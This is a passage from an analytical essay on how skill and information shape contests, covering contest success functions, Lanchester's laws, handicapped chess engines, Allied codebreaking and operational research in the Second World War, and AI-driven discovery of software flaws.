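Uranium was the most urgent shortage, and in August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough. A Soviet mission had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which by one scientist's account saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That reactor started in December 1946, four years after Fermi's. By 1951 the program involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. The bomb was originally planned for 1947, but trouble with plutonium production helped delay the test until August 1949.

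Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who worked on the bomb, says in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) that the spies saved one or two years at most, because his colleagues still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium. The Federation of American Scientists also cites estimates of about two years. Flerov had reason to play down the spies' contribution, but a saving of that size is plausible. The stolen secrets would then have saved about as much time as one or two finds like the 100 tons of uranium oxide.

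Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much the stolen information saved the Soviets, because they did not fully trust it and repeated the work themselves. The comparison with America is also rough, because the war had devastated the Soviet Union, while the United States had plenty of uranium from the Belgian Congo. With the same design, a country that already had reactors and plutonium might have built a bomb within months. The spies also passed on some information about enrichment, but the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

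## How does an edge in skill change the chance of winning?

Fighting a battle is a contest, unlike separating uranium. A general who plans slightly better than the enemy might win nearly every battle or only slightly more than half, depending on how much luck matters.

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied lobbyists competing for political favors, described such contests with a simple formula. If the two sides have strengths x and y, the first side's chance of winning is

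p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The decisiveness parameter m sets how strongly an edge in strength raises the chance of winning. If m is zero, both sides are equally likely to win, whatever their strengths. As m grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100%.

| m | Chance of winning if 10 percent stronger | Chance if twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
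| 3 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% |

In this formula, a side that commits nothing always loses to a side that commits anything at all. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that countries sometimes surrender and still keep something. He proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the two strengths instead of their ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

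Here k plays the role of m. With k at 0.04, a side with 110 units has a 60 percent chance against a side with 100, and so does a side with 1,010 against one with 1,000. A side with nothing still has a 2 percent chance against 100. (Both formulas can also describe shares of a prize, so this can mean keeping 2 percent of it.)

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit a uniform battlefield where both sides are well informed and their weapons keep working. He thought the difference form would fit better where the loser has somewhere to hide, information is poor, or the winner gets tired and distracted. The ratio form might therefore suit a tank battle in open desert, while the difference form might suit a guerrilla war in the mountains.

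Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, showed that both formulas follow from a few general assumptions, mainly that the relative chances of any two contestants don't depend on what a third one does. Each contestant's chance is then its score divided by the sum of everyone's scores. The formula takes the ratio form if doubling everyone's effort leaves the chances unchanged, and the difference form if adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves them unchanged. But the assumptions don't determine m, and a real war may not satisfy them.

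### Skill, cost and effort

The simplest way to model skill is as a multiplier on effort. An army that gets twice as much out of each soldier fights like an army twice the size. Skill can also make effort cheaper, for example if better logistics lets a country keep more soldiers in the field for the same money.

Skill may also change m. Good communications help a stronger army exploit its advantages, so accidents decide fewer battles. A weaker army may attack at night or in fog because confusion improves its chance of winning.

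However, both sides may change their effort when one becomes more skilled. Suppose victory is worth 100 to each side, a unit of effort costs 1, and m is 1 in the ratio form. If they are equally skilled, each does best by spending 25. If one side becomes twice as skilled, its chance of winning rises to 67 percent, and both cut their spending to 22 because the result is less in doubt. The more skilled side's expected gain after costs rises from 25 to 44, and the other's falls from 25 to 11. Halving one side's cost of effort has the same effect as doubling its skill.

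If the less skilled side cares twice as much about winning as its opponent does, it spends 50 to the opponent's 25, and the chances are even again. A determined enemy can therefore cancel a twofold advantage in skill if it has the resources.

In the difference form, the side that cares less may not fight at all. In Hirshleifer's example, victory is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing, which leaves the second with a 7 percent chance of winning. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, extended this to any number of contestants and found that when luck plays more than a small part, at most one of them makes any effort. Rasmusen found that in a rivalry that continues over time, the leader tries harder than the follower, but both try hardest when they are even. A large advantage in skill might therefore lead mostly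 to surrenders, and much of its effect would not appear in the record of battles.

### Lanchester's laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out during the First World War how fast two armies would destroy each other. When soldiers fight with swords, each faces about one opponent at a time, and the extra soldiers in the larger army mostly wait their turn. When they have guns, they can all fire at once and aim at the same few targets. If armies of B and R soldiers are shooting at each other, and each soldier destroys enemies at a rate of b or r, then

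dB/dt = −r·R and dR/dt = −b·B

It follows that b·B² − r·R² stays constant throughout the battle. An army's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its soldiers times the square of their number, which is Lanchester's square law. Under the linear law, which describes a series of duels, b·B − r·R stays constant instead, so quality and numbers count equally. According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), a form of the linear law also applies to indirect fire, such as artillery shelling an area without seeing its targets.

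Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 500 equally good ones. Under the linear law, the larger army wins with 500 soldiers left. Under the square law it has 866 left, because it starts with twice as many guns firing at half as many targets. To fight to a draw, the smaller army needs soldiers twice as good under the linear law and four times as good under the square law. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) notes that at exactly four times, the two armies would wipe each other out.

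A factor of four can come from two more modest advantages. If the smaller army's soldiers shoot twice as well and are half as easy to hit, they are four times as good in Lanchester's sense.

Under the square law, clever planning can also change who wins. If 1,000 soldiers meet 1,400 equally good ones, they lose, and about 980 of the enemy survive. But if their commander catches the enemy in two groups of 700, one after the other, the 1,000 defeat both and have about 140 left. This takes good information and fast movement, but not better shooting.

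Lanchester's laws don't allow for luck. Hirshleifer notes that they are the ratio form when m is infinite, so the side with greater adjusted strength always wins.

### How well do real battles fit?

The square law's best-known success is its fit to the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), by J. H. Engel, found that the law closely reproduced the Americans' daily troop strength. But Engel had no daily figures for the Japanese, and he used the same battle to estimate how fast each side inflicted casualties.

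In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted versions of Lanchester's equations to daily figures for both sides in the two battles. Several versions fit about equally well, but none of the basic laws fit particularly well.

*Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites an analysis of historical land battles in which attackers' casualties grow in proportion to the ratio of attackers to defenders raised to the power 0.685. Twice as many attackers against the same defenders would therefore suffer about 60 percent more casualties, whereas Lanchester's square law predicts fewer. One possible reason is that commanders gather large forces when they expect strong defenses.

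Attempts to estimate m have the same problem. Suppose armies with twice the enemy's numbers win two thirds of their battles, which suggests an m of 1. If the smaller armies fought only where the ground made them 50 percent stronger, the real ratio of strength was 1.33 to 1, and m must be about 2.4 to give the same result. Historians know how many soldiers fought much better than they know how much terrain or rest helped them.

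The economist Sung-Ha Hwang fitted the ratio form, the difference form and a formula that combines them to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. He noted that there was no consensus about which form is more realistic, so there is no agreed value of m for war either. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) found that superior numbers were associated with success in battle throughout the period from 1600 to 1973, contrary to the emphasis on technology in other recent work. Numbers don't explain everything, though. Trevor Dupuy's curves for the Second World War put the break-even point slightly away from equal forces, which he attributed to the quality of German units.

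### Repeated contests

A small edge matters much more if the two sides compete many times. A side with a 55 percent chance of winning each round has an 84 percent chance of winning most of 101 independent rounds, and a 99.9 percent chance of winning most of 1,001. When m is 1, a side with a 10 percent edge in strength has a 52 percent chance of winning one round and a 68 percent chance of winning most of 101. Raising m to about 8 would give that side the same 68 percent chance in a single round.

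This works only if the rounds are independent. If one side has misunderstood how a new weapon works, it may lose every engagement for the same reason until it finds the mistake. In the extreme case, whatever decides the first round also decides all the others, and the more skilled side's chance of winning a 101-round contest stays at 55 percent.

Repetition can also stop helping the more skilled side if a single defeat is decisive. A country that wins 99 percent of its encounters, but would be destroyed by one defeat, has a 36 percent chance of surviving 101 of them. The more skilled side therefore wants many small, separate engagements, while its opponent may do better to seek one decisive battle.

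### Chess ratings and computing power

Chess is a contest with millions of recorded results. Players' skill is measured in Elo points, and a player who is d points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. As Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain, this is the ratio form on a logarithmic scale. Each 400 points multiply a player's strength by ten.

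*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. That is about four times the strength, so if computing counts as effort, m is about 0.6. Twice the computing then gives an expected score of only 60 percent, but a million times as much gives 99.98 percent. Programmers also found better methods during those years, which may explain some of the gain. In Hex, a simpler board game, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that ten times as much computing added about 500 Elo points until the programs approached perfect play, which corresponds to an m of 1.25.

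The gains also shrink as programs get stronger. *Useful data*, a page from the wiki of the chess program Stockfish, includes older tests in which eight times as much thinking time gave an advantage of about 393 points when the opponent had 10 seconds plus a little extra per move, but 218 when the opponent had a minute. In the longer games, the side with more time won 561, drew 434 and lost 5. In *Doubling of time control*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, one member estimated that doubling the time would eventually add nothing because every game would be a draw.

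Programs are still getting stronger by some measures, but extra strength stopped mattering against people long ago because the programs' chance of winning was already near 100 percent. Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion.

### Skill against material

A handicap makes such lopsided contests interesting again. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program based on neural networks, and several people working independently of the main project have adapted it to play with a piece missing. In beginners' books, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Between strong players, an extra knight normally decides the game.

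Starting with extra material doesn't decide the game against the chess program Leela. *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) recounts Leela's play in 2025 against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the programs on his home computers. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers slow games with prize money and precautions against cheating. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) has the latest results, from a challenge in which titled players competed for $300. Leela started without its queen, and the players started without one knight.

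| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for each human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes | Leela won 14, drew 2, lost 2 |
| Knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Even less | Drawn match |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes | Xiong won 20–14 |

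(The times leave out the seconds that players gain with each move.) Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at this speed, was the only participant to win the challenge. The runner-up scored 25–32, and nobody else came close to an even score.

The handicap an engine can give and still win depends heavily on how long its human opponent has to think. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, giving up a rook makes the engine an even match for an international master (the title below grandmaster) rated about 2400, and giving up a knight makes it an even match for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. These estimates are rough because the Jerusalem players were mostly young and probably better than their ratings. In fast games, Leela played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. Kaufman puts the difference between the two speeds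 at roughly 600 rating points.

Leela wins by complicating the game until its opponent makes mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody whose accuracy was below 97 percent, as measured by the chess site Lichess, beat it at rook odds. Leela also avoids even exchanges of pieces because, as Kaufman explains, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. As in Lanchester's model of combat, the ratio between the armies matters more than the difference.

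More calculation doesn't always help in these games. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that earlier versions of Leela got better at odds games as they examined more positions, but past a certain point they began to play like ordinary chess programs and got worse. A likely reason is that every move loses against perfect replies, so a deep search doesn't identify the moves that would trouble a person. A different search method added 150 points against human players. Much of Leela's advantage therefore comes from exploiting its opponents' weaknesses.

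Opponents can also adapt. In the discussion of Nakamura's match, an amateur posted three draws against Leela at rook odds. He blocked the position with pawns and then moved his king back and forth, sometimes for dozens of moves, while Leela found no way through. This was the kind of refuge Hirshleifer had in mind. Leela's skill could make up for the missing rook when the opponent tried to win, but it helped much less when he was content to draw.

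### How war differs from chess

Leela's handicap versions had played more than a million games by December 2025. No general can fight a million practice wars against real enemies.

Chess players also see the whole board, but in war a brilliant plan may fail because the planners didn't know about an enemy division behind a hill. Skill still helps when information is hidden, and it gains new uses, such as deception and spying. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat tables of five professionals whose cards it couldn't see. But it took 10,000 hands to show this convincingly, because luck can hide a small edge for a long time. A war may have only a few decisive battles, and chance events such as storms can change the outcome of any of them.

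Skill could matter more in war than in chess, because scientists and engineers can change what their side's forces are able to do by inventing radar or a better torpedo, whereas even a perfect chess player can't make a knight move like a queen. But skill could also matter less in war, because a country with enough factories can lose most of its tanks and build more, which a chess player can't do with captured pieces.

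Chess players can only make moves on the board, but a country losing a war can retreat, look for allies, blockade its enemy's ports or start a guerrilla war after its army surrenders. If a person losing to the chess engine Leela could also act outside the game, they could unplug the computer. These options often help the side with more territory, allies or physical access, but a clever side can use them too, for instance by persuading a third country to join the war.

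## What did codebreaking win in the Second World War?

During the Second World War the Allies often knew where enemy forces were and what they planned to do, because they were reading the enemy's secret radio messages. They called the intelligence from the most important enemy ciphers Ultra. Much of it came from German military messages enciphered on Enigma, a machine that scrambled each letter using settings that changed daily.

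The British codebreakers worked at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London. They guessed part of a message's original text, such as the standard opening of a weather report. Electromechanical machines called bombes then eliminated the settings that could not have turned that text into the letters received. By early 1945 about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley and its outstations, and Britain had around 200 bombes. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, cites an estimate that Bletchley cost at least £12 million, or about $50 million at the time. That is less than 3 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost.

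A decrypt protected a convoy only if the warning arrived in time for the ships to turn. On the morning of October 12, 1941, codebreakers at Bletchley had the cipher settings for October 10 and began translating at 8:30. At 10:40 they warned the navy's intelligence center in London that four German submarines (U-boats) threatened convoy SC 48, which was sailing from Canada to Liverpool. London advised Washington at 11:10, and the convoy received orders to change course at 1:15. Three days later the convoy lost three ships when it ran by chance into another U-boat, whose instructions Bletchley had read 26 hours too late.

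### The Atlantic from 1941 to 1943

Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, considered the Atlantic one of Ultra's great successes. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), he reports that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941. Bletchley began reading naval Enigma with little delay that June, and the monthly average fell to 120,000 tons for the rest of the year. He cites a calculation that steering convoys around the U-boats saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships.

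If the earlier rate had continued for six months, the U-boats would have sunk about 970,000 tons more than they did. The other third of the estimate allows for the growing number of U-boats at sea, so it depends on how much the additional ones would have sunk. Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean. Hinsley gives Ultra indirect credit for this too, because Ultra had helped the British sink so many supply ships there. Oehlen, however, finds little change in monthly losses around the time the codebreaking began, possibly because the Allies were still learning to use it.

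In February 1942 the German navy changed the U-boats' cipher, and Bletchley could not read it for about ten months. Sinkings of Allied ships rose two- to threefold. But the United States had just entered the war, ships along its coast were sailing alone and without escorts, and Germany was sending out more U-boats, so monthly totals can't isolate the effect of the cipher change. The following winter provides somewhat better evidence. Bletchley broke the new cipher in December, and sinkings fell until the end of February even though more U-boats were on patrol. However, bad weather also hampered the U-boats during this period.

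By March 1943 there were too many U-boats to steer around. Behrens (1954), in *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*, a study for the US Navy, gives these losses for the North Atlantic:

| Month in 1943 | Merchant ships sunk | U-boats sunk |
|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 |
| March | 48 | 6 |
| April | 20 | 10 |
| May | 19 | 34 |

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, withdrew them from the North Atlantic in May. Bletchley had been reading their messages in March as well, so codebreaking alone doesn't explain the reversal. Hinsley attributes it to stronger escorts, long-range aircraft and better radar, and says Ultra greatly increased their effect.

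### The effect of a single message

Oehlen avoided the problem with monthly totals by studying individual U-boats. The data come from 43,272 decrypted messages from December 1942 to the end of the war and the records of 676 U-boats. Each time a decrypt revealed a U-boat's position, Oehlen compared that boat with others on patrol that had not revealed theirs in the previous five days.

Before the message, sinkings followed similar trends in the two groups. For at least five days afterward, the exposed U-boats sank about 80 percent fewer merchant ships. An average U-boat sank one merchant ship for every 112 days on patrol, but at the reduced rate it would have needed almost 600 days. Decrypts that didn't mention a position had almost no effect. Direction-finding stations could get a rough location from any radio signal, so this suggests that the contents of the messages mattered.

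U-boats did not report their positions at random, though. A captain low on fuel might have reported his position and then left the hunting area, and he would have sunk nothing even if nobody had read the message. The result holds when Oehlen leaves out messages that mention convoys and adjusts for location and time at sea, but these checks can't rule out every such explanation.

Oehlen also compared odd-numbered and even-numbered days. The German navy changed some Enigma settings only on odd-numbered days, so the codebreakers needed about eight hours less to find the settings for even-numbered days. U-boats hit 23 percent fewer ships on those days. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the absolute difference was about as large when Bletchley could not read the cipher. Losses were much higher then, so the difference was only 6 percent and could easily have been chance.

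Oehlen uses the 80 percent figure to calculate that rerouting saved 322 ships from December 1942 on. Sinking more U-boats saved another 99. The Allies actually lost 601 ships, so decrypts reduced losses by about 40 percent. A separate comparison with Italian and Japanese submarines gives 32 percent. The total of 421 ships is a rough estimate, since a convoy that avoided one U-boat might have met another, and Dönitz might have used his boats differently if fewer convoys had escaped.

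In *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1953), the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group tried to measure the benefits of rerouting convoys, and failed. Groups of U-boats found a convoy in 16 of 20 cases when the Allies had timely decrypts, and in 15 of 17 when they did not. With so few cases, the difference means little. The Allies also diverted almost every convoy at least once, sometimes because of ice or storms, and the analysts couldn't tell which diversions were due to decrypts.

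### The cost of using a secret

The Allies sank only about one extra U-boat for every 90 decrypts that gave a position. Oehlen thinks they often held back on purpose. If U-boats had kept meeting warships in empty ocean, the Germans might have changed their ciphers. Rerouting merchant ships was safer because the Germans didn't know how many they should have found. In the Mediterranean, when the British learned of supply ships from Ultra, they attacked only if a second source, such as a reconnaissance plane, could explain how they had found them.

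Several patterns fit this explanation. Decrypts mostly endangered U-boats with successful commanders, had more effect late in the war, when there was less future intelligence to lose, and had more effect in American waters than in British ones. American officers described themselves as less cautious than the British. But a shortage of ships and aircraft could explain some of this, since the Allies would have sent the few they had after the most dangerous U-boats. Oehlen estimates that hunting U-boats as effectively from the start as in 1944 and 1945 would have saved about 80 more ships, assuming the Germans had not realized that their messages were being read. They investigated several times but always concluded that Enigma was secure.

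In the summer of 1943, American carrier groups in the mid-Atlantic used decrypts more aggressively. The Operations Evaluation Group found that a U-boat had a 2.0 percent chance of being sunk on any day when a recent decrypt had exposed it, compared with 0.6 percent otherwise. Only five of the exposed boats were sunk, so the threefold difference is uncertain. The advantage dropped sharply if decryption took more than five or six days.

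### What the Germans read

German codebreakers were reading Allied messages too. According to the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*, Germany had the advantage early in the war because British communications were so insecure.

Behrens used the U-boat command's captured war diary to study 266 convoys that crossed the North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1944. The diary mentions useful decrypts about 39 of them. U-boats found these convoys at about twice the rate of the others, allowing for the number of U-boats and convoys at sea. Behrens estimates that without decrypts, U-boats would have found 78 convoys instead of 91 and sunk 64 fewer ships (199 instead of 263). The true difference may have been closer to 100 ships, since the diary probably doesn't mention every decrypt that helped.

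The doubling may be an overestimate, however, because the diary mentions decrypts mainly when Dönitz acted on them, and he may have chosen the convoys that were easiest to catch. The 1953 report counted every convoy about which the Germans had good information, whether or not they used it. By that measure, U-boats found such convoys only about 1.6 times as readily as others.

More intelligence did not always lead the Germans to more convoys. The share of convoys with useful decrypts in the diary rose from 3 percent in late 1942 to 27 percent in early 1943, yet each U-boat became less effective at finding convoys overall. Allied aircraft forced U-boats to stay underwater, and Allied codebreakers helped convoys avoid them. Dönitz also preferred to send many U-boats after one convoy. In May 1943 about 40 U-boats chased convoy ONS 5, which left hardly any to pursue the other convoys he knew about.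 The Allies changed their convoy cipher in June, and the Germans learned little of use from it after that.

### Knowing the plan at Crete and Alamein

In May 1941 Bletchley gave the defenders of Crete full details of the German attack in good time, but they still lost the island. Many had left their heavy weapons in Greece, and they had almost no aircraft. The warning did help them kill so many German paratroopers that Hitler lost his enthusiasm for large airborne invasions.

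Ultra was more valuable in North Africa in the summer of 1942, when the German general Erwin Rommel was advancing on Egypt. Claude Auchinleck, the British commander, believed that without it Rommel would have reached Cairo. But Hinsley thinks Ultra mattered less at the battle of Alamein that autumn than Britain's superiority of about 5 to 1 in tanks and aircraft. Decrypts guided the attacks that sank 45 percent of the cargo sent to Rommel in October, so part of that superiority may have come from Ultra, which makes it hard to divide the credit between information and force.

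The British also didn't always make good use of what they knew. They failed to cut off Rommel's retreat after Alamein despite a continuous stream of decrypts. Hinsley believes more careful attention to Ultra might have prevented the failure at Arnhem in 1944 and the surprise of Germany's Ardennes offensive that winter.

### Midway

The Battle of Midway in June 1942 is probably the clearest case of codebreaking deciding a battle. Japan planned to seize Midway, an American atoll in the Pacific, and destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. Codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of the Japanese navy's main code, in which the target appeared only as "AF". To test their guess that AF was Midway, they had the base there report over the radio that it was running out of fresh water. The Americans soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

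Admiral Chester Nimitz sent his three available carriers to wait northeast of Midway, and they had already passed when Japanese submarines arrived to watch for them. He had the third carrier only because shipyard workers in Hawaii had patched up the damaged *Yorktown* in about three days.

The ambush nearly failed anyway. The American carriers' torpedo bombers attacked first, but they scored no hits and most were lost. One group of dive bombers, low on fuel, found the Japanese carriers only because its leader followed a lone destroyer. It arrived at almost the same time as dive bombers from another carrier, and together they wrecked three of Japan's four carriers within minutes. American planes fatally damaged the fourth that afternoon, and the United States lost the *Yorktown*.

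Information was so valuable at Midway because the carrier forces were fairly evenly matched and a single successful attack could destroy a carrier. If Nimitz had had no carriers to send, the same warning might only have helped him evacuate the island.

### Did Ultra shorten the war by two years?

Hinsley called Ultra a "war-shortener" rather than a "war winner" (Langhorne, 2017, *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*). He thought the war would certainly have lasted one year longer without it, and perhaps two. The BBC cites a British official history that put the figure at two to four years.

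Hinsley thinks that without Ultra, the invasion of France might have waited until 1946. He argues that Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, and the Allies would have needed at least another year to reopen the Mediterranean. Even if they had skipped that campaign to concentrate on France, the U-boats would have remained too strong for an invasion in 1944. Moving ships from the Pacific might have allowed one in the spring of 1945, but by then Germany would have finished its coastal defenses and begun using jet aircraft and better U-boats. The Allies would also have known less about the defenders than they did in 1944, when they knew the identity and location of all 58 German divisions in the west with only two important errors.

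The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that the Allies would have adapted little. If sinkings had been higher, they could have moved long-range aircraft to the Atlantic sooner or built more ships. Oehlen's 421 ships amount to less than a sixth of the 2,710 Liberty ships, which were standard cargo ships, that American yards built during the war. The US government also canceled hundreds of shipbuilding contracts before the war ended. New ships would not have replaced lost crews or cargoes, but these figures suggest that shipping losses after 1942 would have delayed an invasion by months rather than years. If the Soviet army had kept advancing, a later invasion of France would have delayed Germany's defeat by less than it delayed the invasion.

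Other historians doubt that the U-boats ever came close to winning. *Demolishing U-Boat Myths* (Enos) explains that Clay Blair, in *Hitler's U-Boat War*, argued that they never threatened to cut off Britain. *The Battle of the Atlantic* (Keegan 2007) cites Blair's count that U-boats sank only 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys, and concludes that the Allies could have won in the Atlantic without codebreakers. But rerouting convoys is one reason so few ships were sunk, and the count leaves out ships sailing alone. *More a Database Than a Book* (Padfield) also criticizes Blair for not giving detailed sources. Hinsley agreed that the Allies would have won without Ultra, but Keegan's conclusion doesn't settle how much longer they would have needed.

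John Ferris, who wrote the 2020 authorized history of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, gives a much lower estimate than Hinsley. In a CNN interview republished by MyJoyOnline, he said Bletchley made victory easier and "quicker by several months". Bell (2001) likewise finds in *Decoding History* that historians often exaggerated Ultra's importance after it became public in 1974.

The atomic bomb makes a long delay even less likely. Germany surrendered in May 1945, three months before the United States bombed Hiroshima. If the war had lasted two more years, Germany would have been fighting until May 1947, and by then American factories could have produced dozens of bombs. Allied leaders might have hesitated to use them in Europe, and Germany might have survived the first few, so the bomb doesn't set a strict limit. But it makes a delay of several months, or perhaps a year, more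 plausible than one of two years or more.

### Finding software flaws in 2026

AI has recently made software flaws, another kind of secret, much easier to discover. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, published by Clubic in November 2026, reports more than 100,000 flaws for the year so far. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. At that share, twice as many flaws would mean twice as many exploited ones, although VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws rose much less in the first half of the year. As with Enigma, using the secret may reveal it, because victims can investigate the attack and fix the flaw.

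Defenders have their own bottleneck in fixing the flaws that are found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found, with 217 listed as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Many such programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to check each report and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Companies with large engineering teams can work much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Its customers are still protected only after they install the updates.

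## What did operational research add to Allied forces?

Codebreakers told commanders where the enemy was, and operational researchers used data and fairly simple mathematics to help them get more from the ships, aircraft and guns they already had. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) gives the example of soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits. They had two tubs for washing and two for rinsing, but washing took three times as long as rinsing. A researcher suggested using three for washing and one for rinsing. This let 50 percent more soldiers through, and on most days the queue disappeared.

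The physicist Patrick Blackett led several of the first British operational research groups. He set up one for anti-aircraft guns in September 1940. In March 1941 he became scientific adviser to Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that hunted U-boats, and in January 1942 he took charge of operational research for the navy. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) reports that the Coastal Command section never had more than about 25 members. By comparison, Bletchley Park had thousands. Lancaster University notes that Blackett's team included biologists and physiologists as well as physicists and mathematicians.

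Much of the evidence for what these groups achieved comes from their own members. The Air Ministry relied mainly on accounts that the research sections prepared after the war, and Morse and Kimball had belonged to the US Navy's group.

### Depth charges

Up to August 1941, only about 1 percent of depth-charge attacks by Coastal Command aircraft definitely sank the U-boat, and another 2.5 percent probably did. The physicist E. J. Williams found that one reason was the depth at which the charges exploded. Crews set them for 100 to 150 feet underwater, which suited a U-boat that had dived some time earlier, but by then the crew could only guess where it was. In about 40 percent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had disappeared less than 15 seconds before, so the crew knew where to aim. But the charges were lethal only within 15 to 20 feet, and they exploded far below the U-boat.

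Williams recommended concentrating on U-boats at or near the surface. Morse and Kimball report that analysts expected changing the depth-charge setting from 50 to 25 feet to at least triple the chance of success, and that effectiveness more than doubled within a few months. They describe this gain as the result of the new setting, with no substantial change in equipment.

The shallower setting probably accounts for only part of the doubling. According to the Air Ministry, the original fuses didn't work at depths of less than 100 feet, and one that worked at 25 feet arrived only in July 1942. Charges with a more powerful explosive, Torpex, had arrived in April. The chance of a kill grows with the cube of the lethal radius, so if Torpex widened the radius by 20 percent, it would have raised kills by over 70 percent on its own.

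Air attacks on U-boats were still disappointing at the end of 1942. The researchers wanted to drop more small bombs, while the air staff wanted bigger ones. Photographs of attacks showed that poor aim was a more urgent problem. Crews thought their error along the line of flight was about 20 yards, but it was 50 to 60. They also allowed too much for the U-boat's forward movement, so the average attack landed about 60 yards too far ahead. By 1944 about 40 percent of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal, compared with 2 or 3 percent in 1941. Better weapons and training also contributed to the improvement.

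### Larger convoys

Records of attacks suggested that larger convoys were safer, although the Admiralty had preferred smaller ones. Morse and Kimball found that in North Atlantic attacks in 1941 and 1942, the number of ships sunk per attack did not depend on convoy size. Losses rose with the number of U-boats and fell with the number of escorts.

According to the Naval Submarine League, the explanation for why larger convoys lost a smaller share of their ships came after the statistics. Suppose four convoys each have 20 ships, 6 escorts and a perimeter of 20 miles, so the escorts are 3.3 miles apart. A single convoy of 80 ships covers four times the area, but its perimeter is only twice as long. The same 24 escorts are then 1.7 miles apart, and a U-boat is about half as likely to slip between them. If it does get in, it has time to sink only a few ships, however large the convoy is.

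The U-boats also have fewer convoys to find. If they have a one in four chance of finding each convoy and sink four ships per attack, they sink an average of four ships from the small convoys and one from the large convoy. If the tighter screen stops half the attacks, the large convoy's average loss falls to half a ship. The real gain would be smaller, because lookouts can see a large convoy from farther away and U-boats that miss it may find another target.

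Larger convoys required new sailing schedules but no new ships. Blackett's findings went to a cabinet committee in February 1943, and the U-boats withdrew from the North Atlantic in May. Morse and Kimball attribute the withdrawal partly to larger convoys with larger escorts. But the Allies were also getting more escorts, aircraft and radar, so the withdrawal alone isn't enough to determine how much convoy size contributed. The earlier records of losses per attack are better evidence of its effect.

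### A tactic the U-boats never used

German scientists improved torpedoes and decoys, but apparently nobody in Germany modeled battles between convoys and groups of U-boats. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) examines what Germany may have lost as a result. U-boat commanders usually attacked independently, and the most admired ones slipped inside the convoy to pick their targets. In 1940 British naval analysts worried about a different tactic, in which a U-boat would stay about 8,000 yards from the convoy's center and fire a salvo at the convoy as a whole.

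A torpedo fired this way hits if a ship happens to be in its path. A convoy four times as large has about twice as many ships along each mile of horizon, so the torpedo is twice as likely to hit. This reverses the advantage of large convoys. The escorts' closer spacing doesn't help, because the U-boats never have to pass the escorts.

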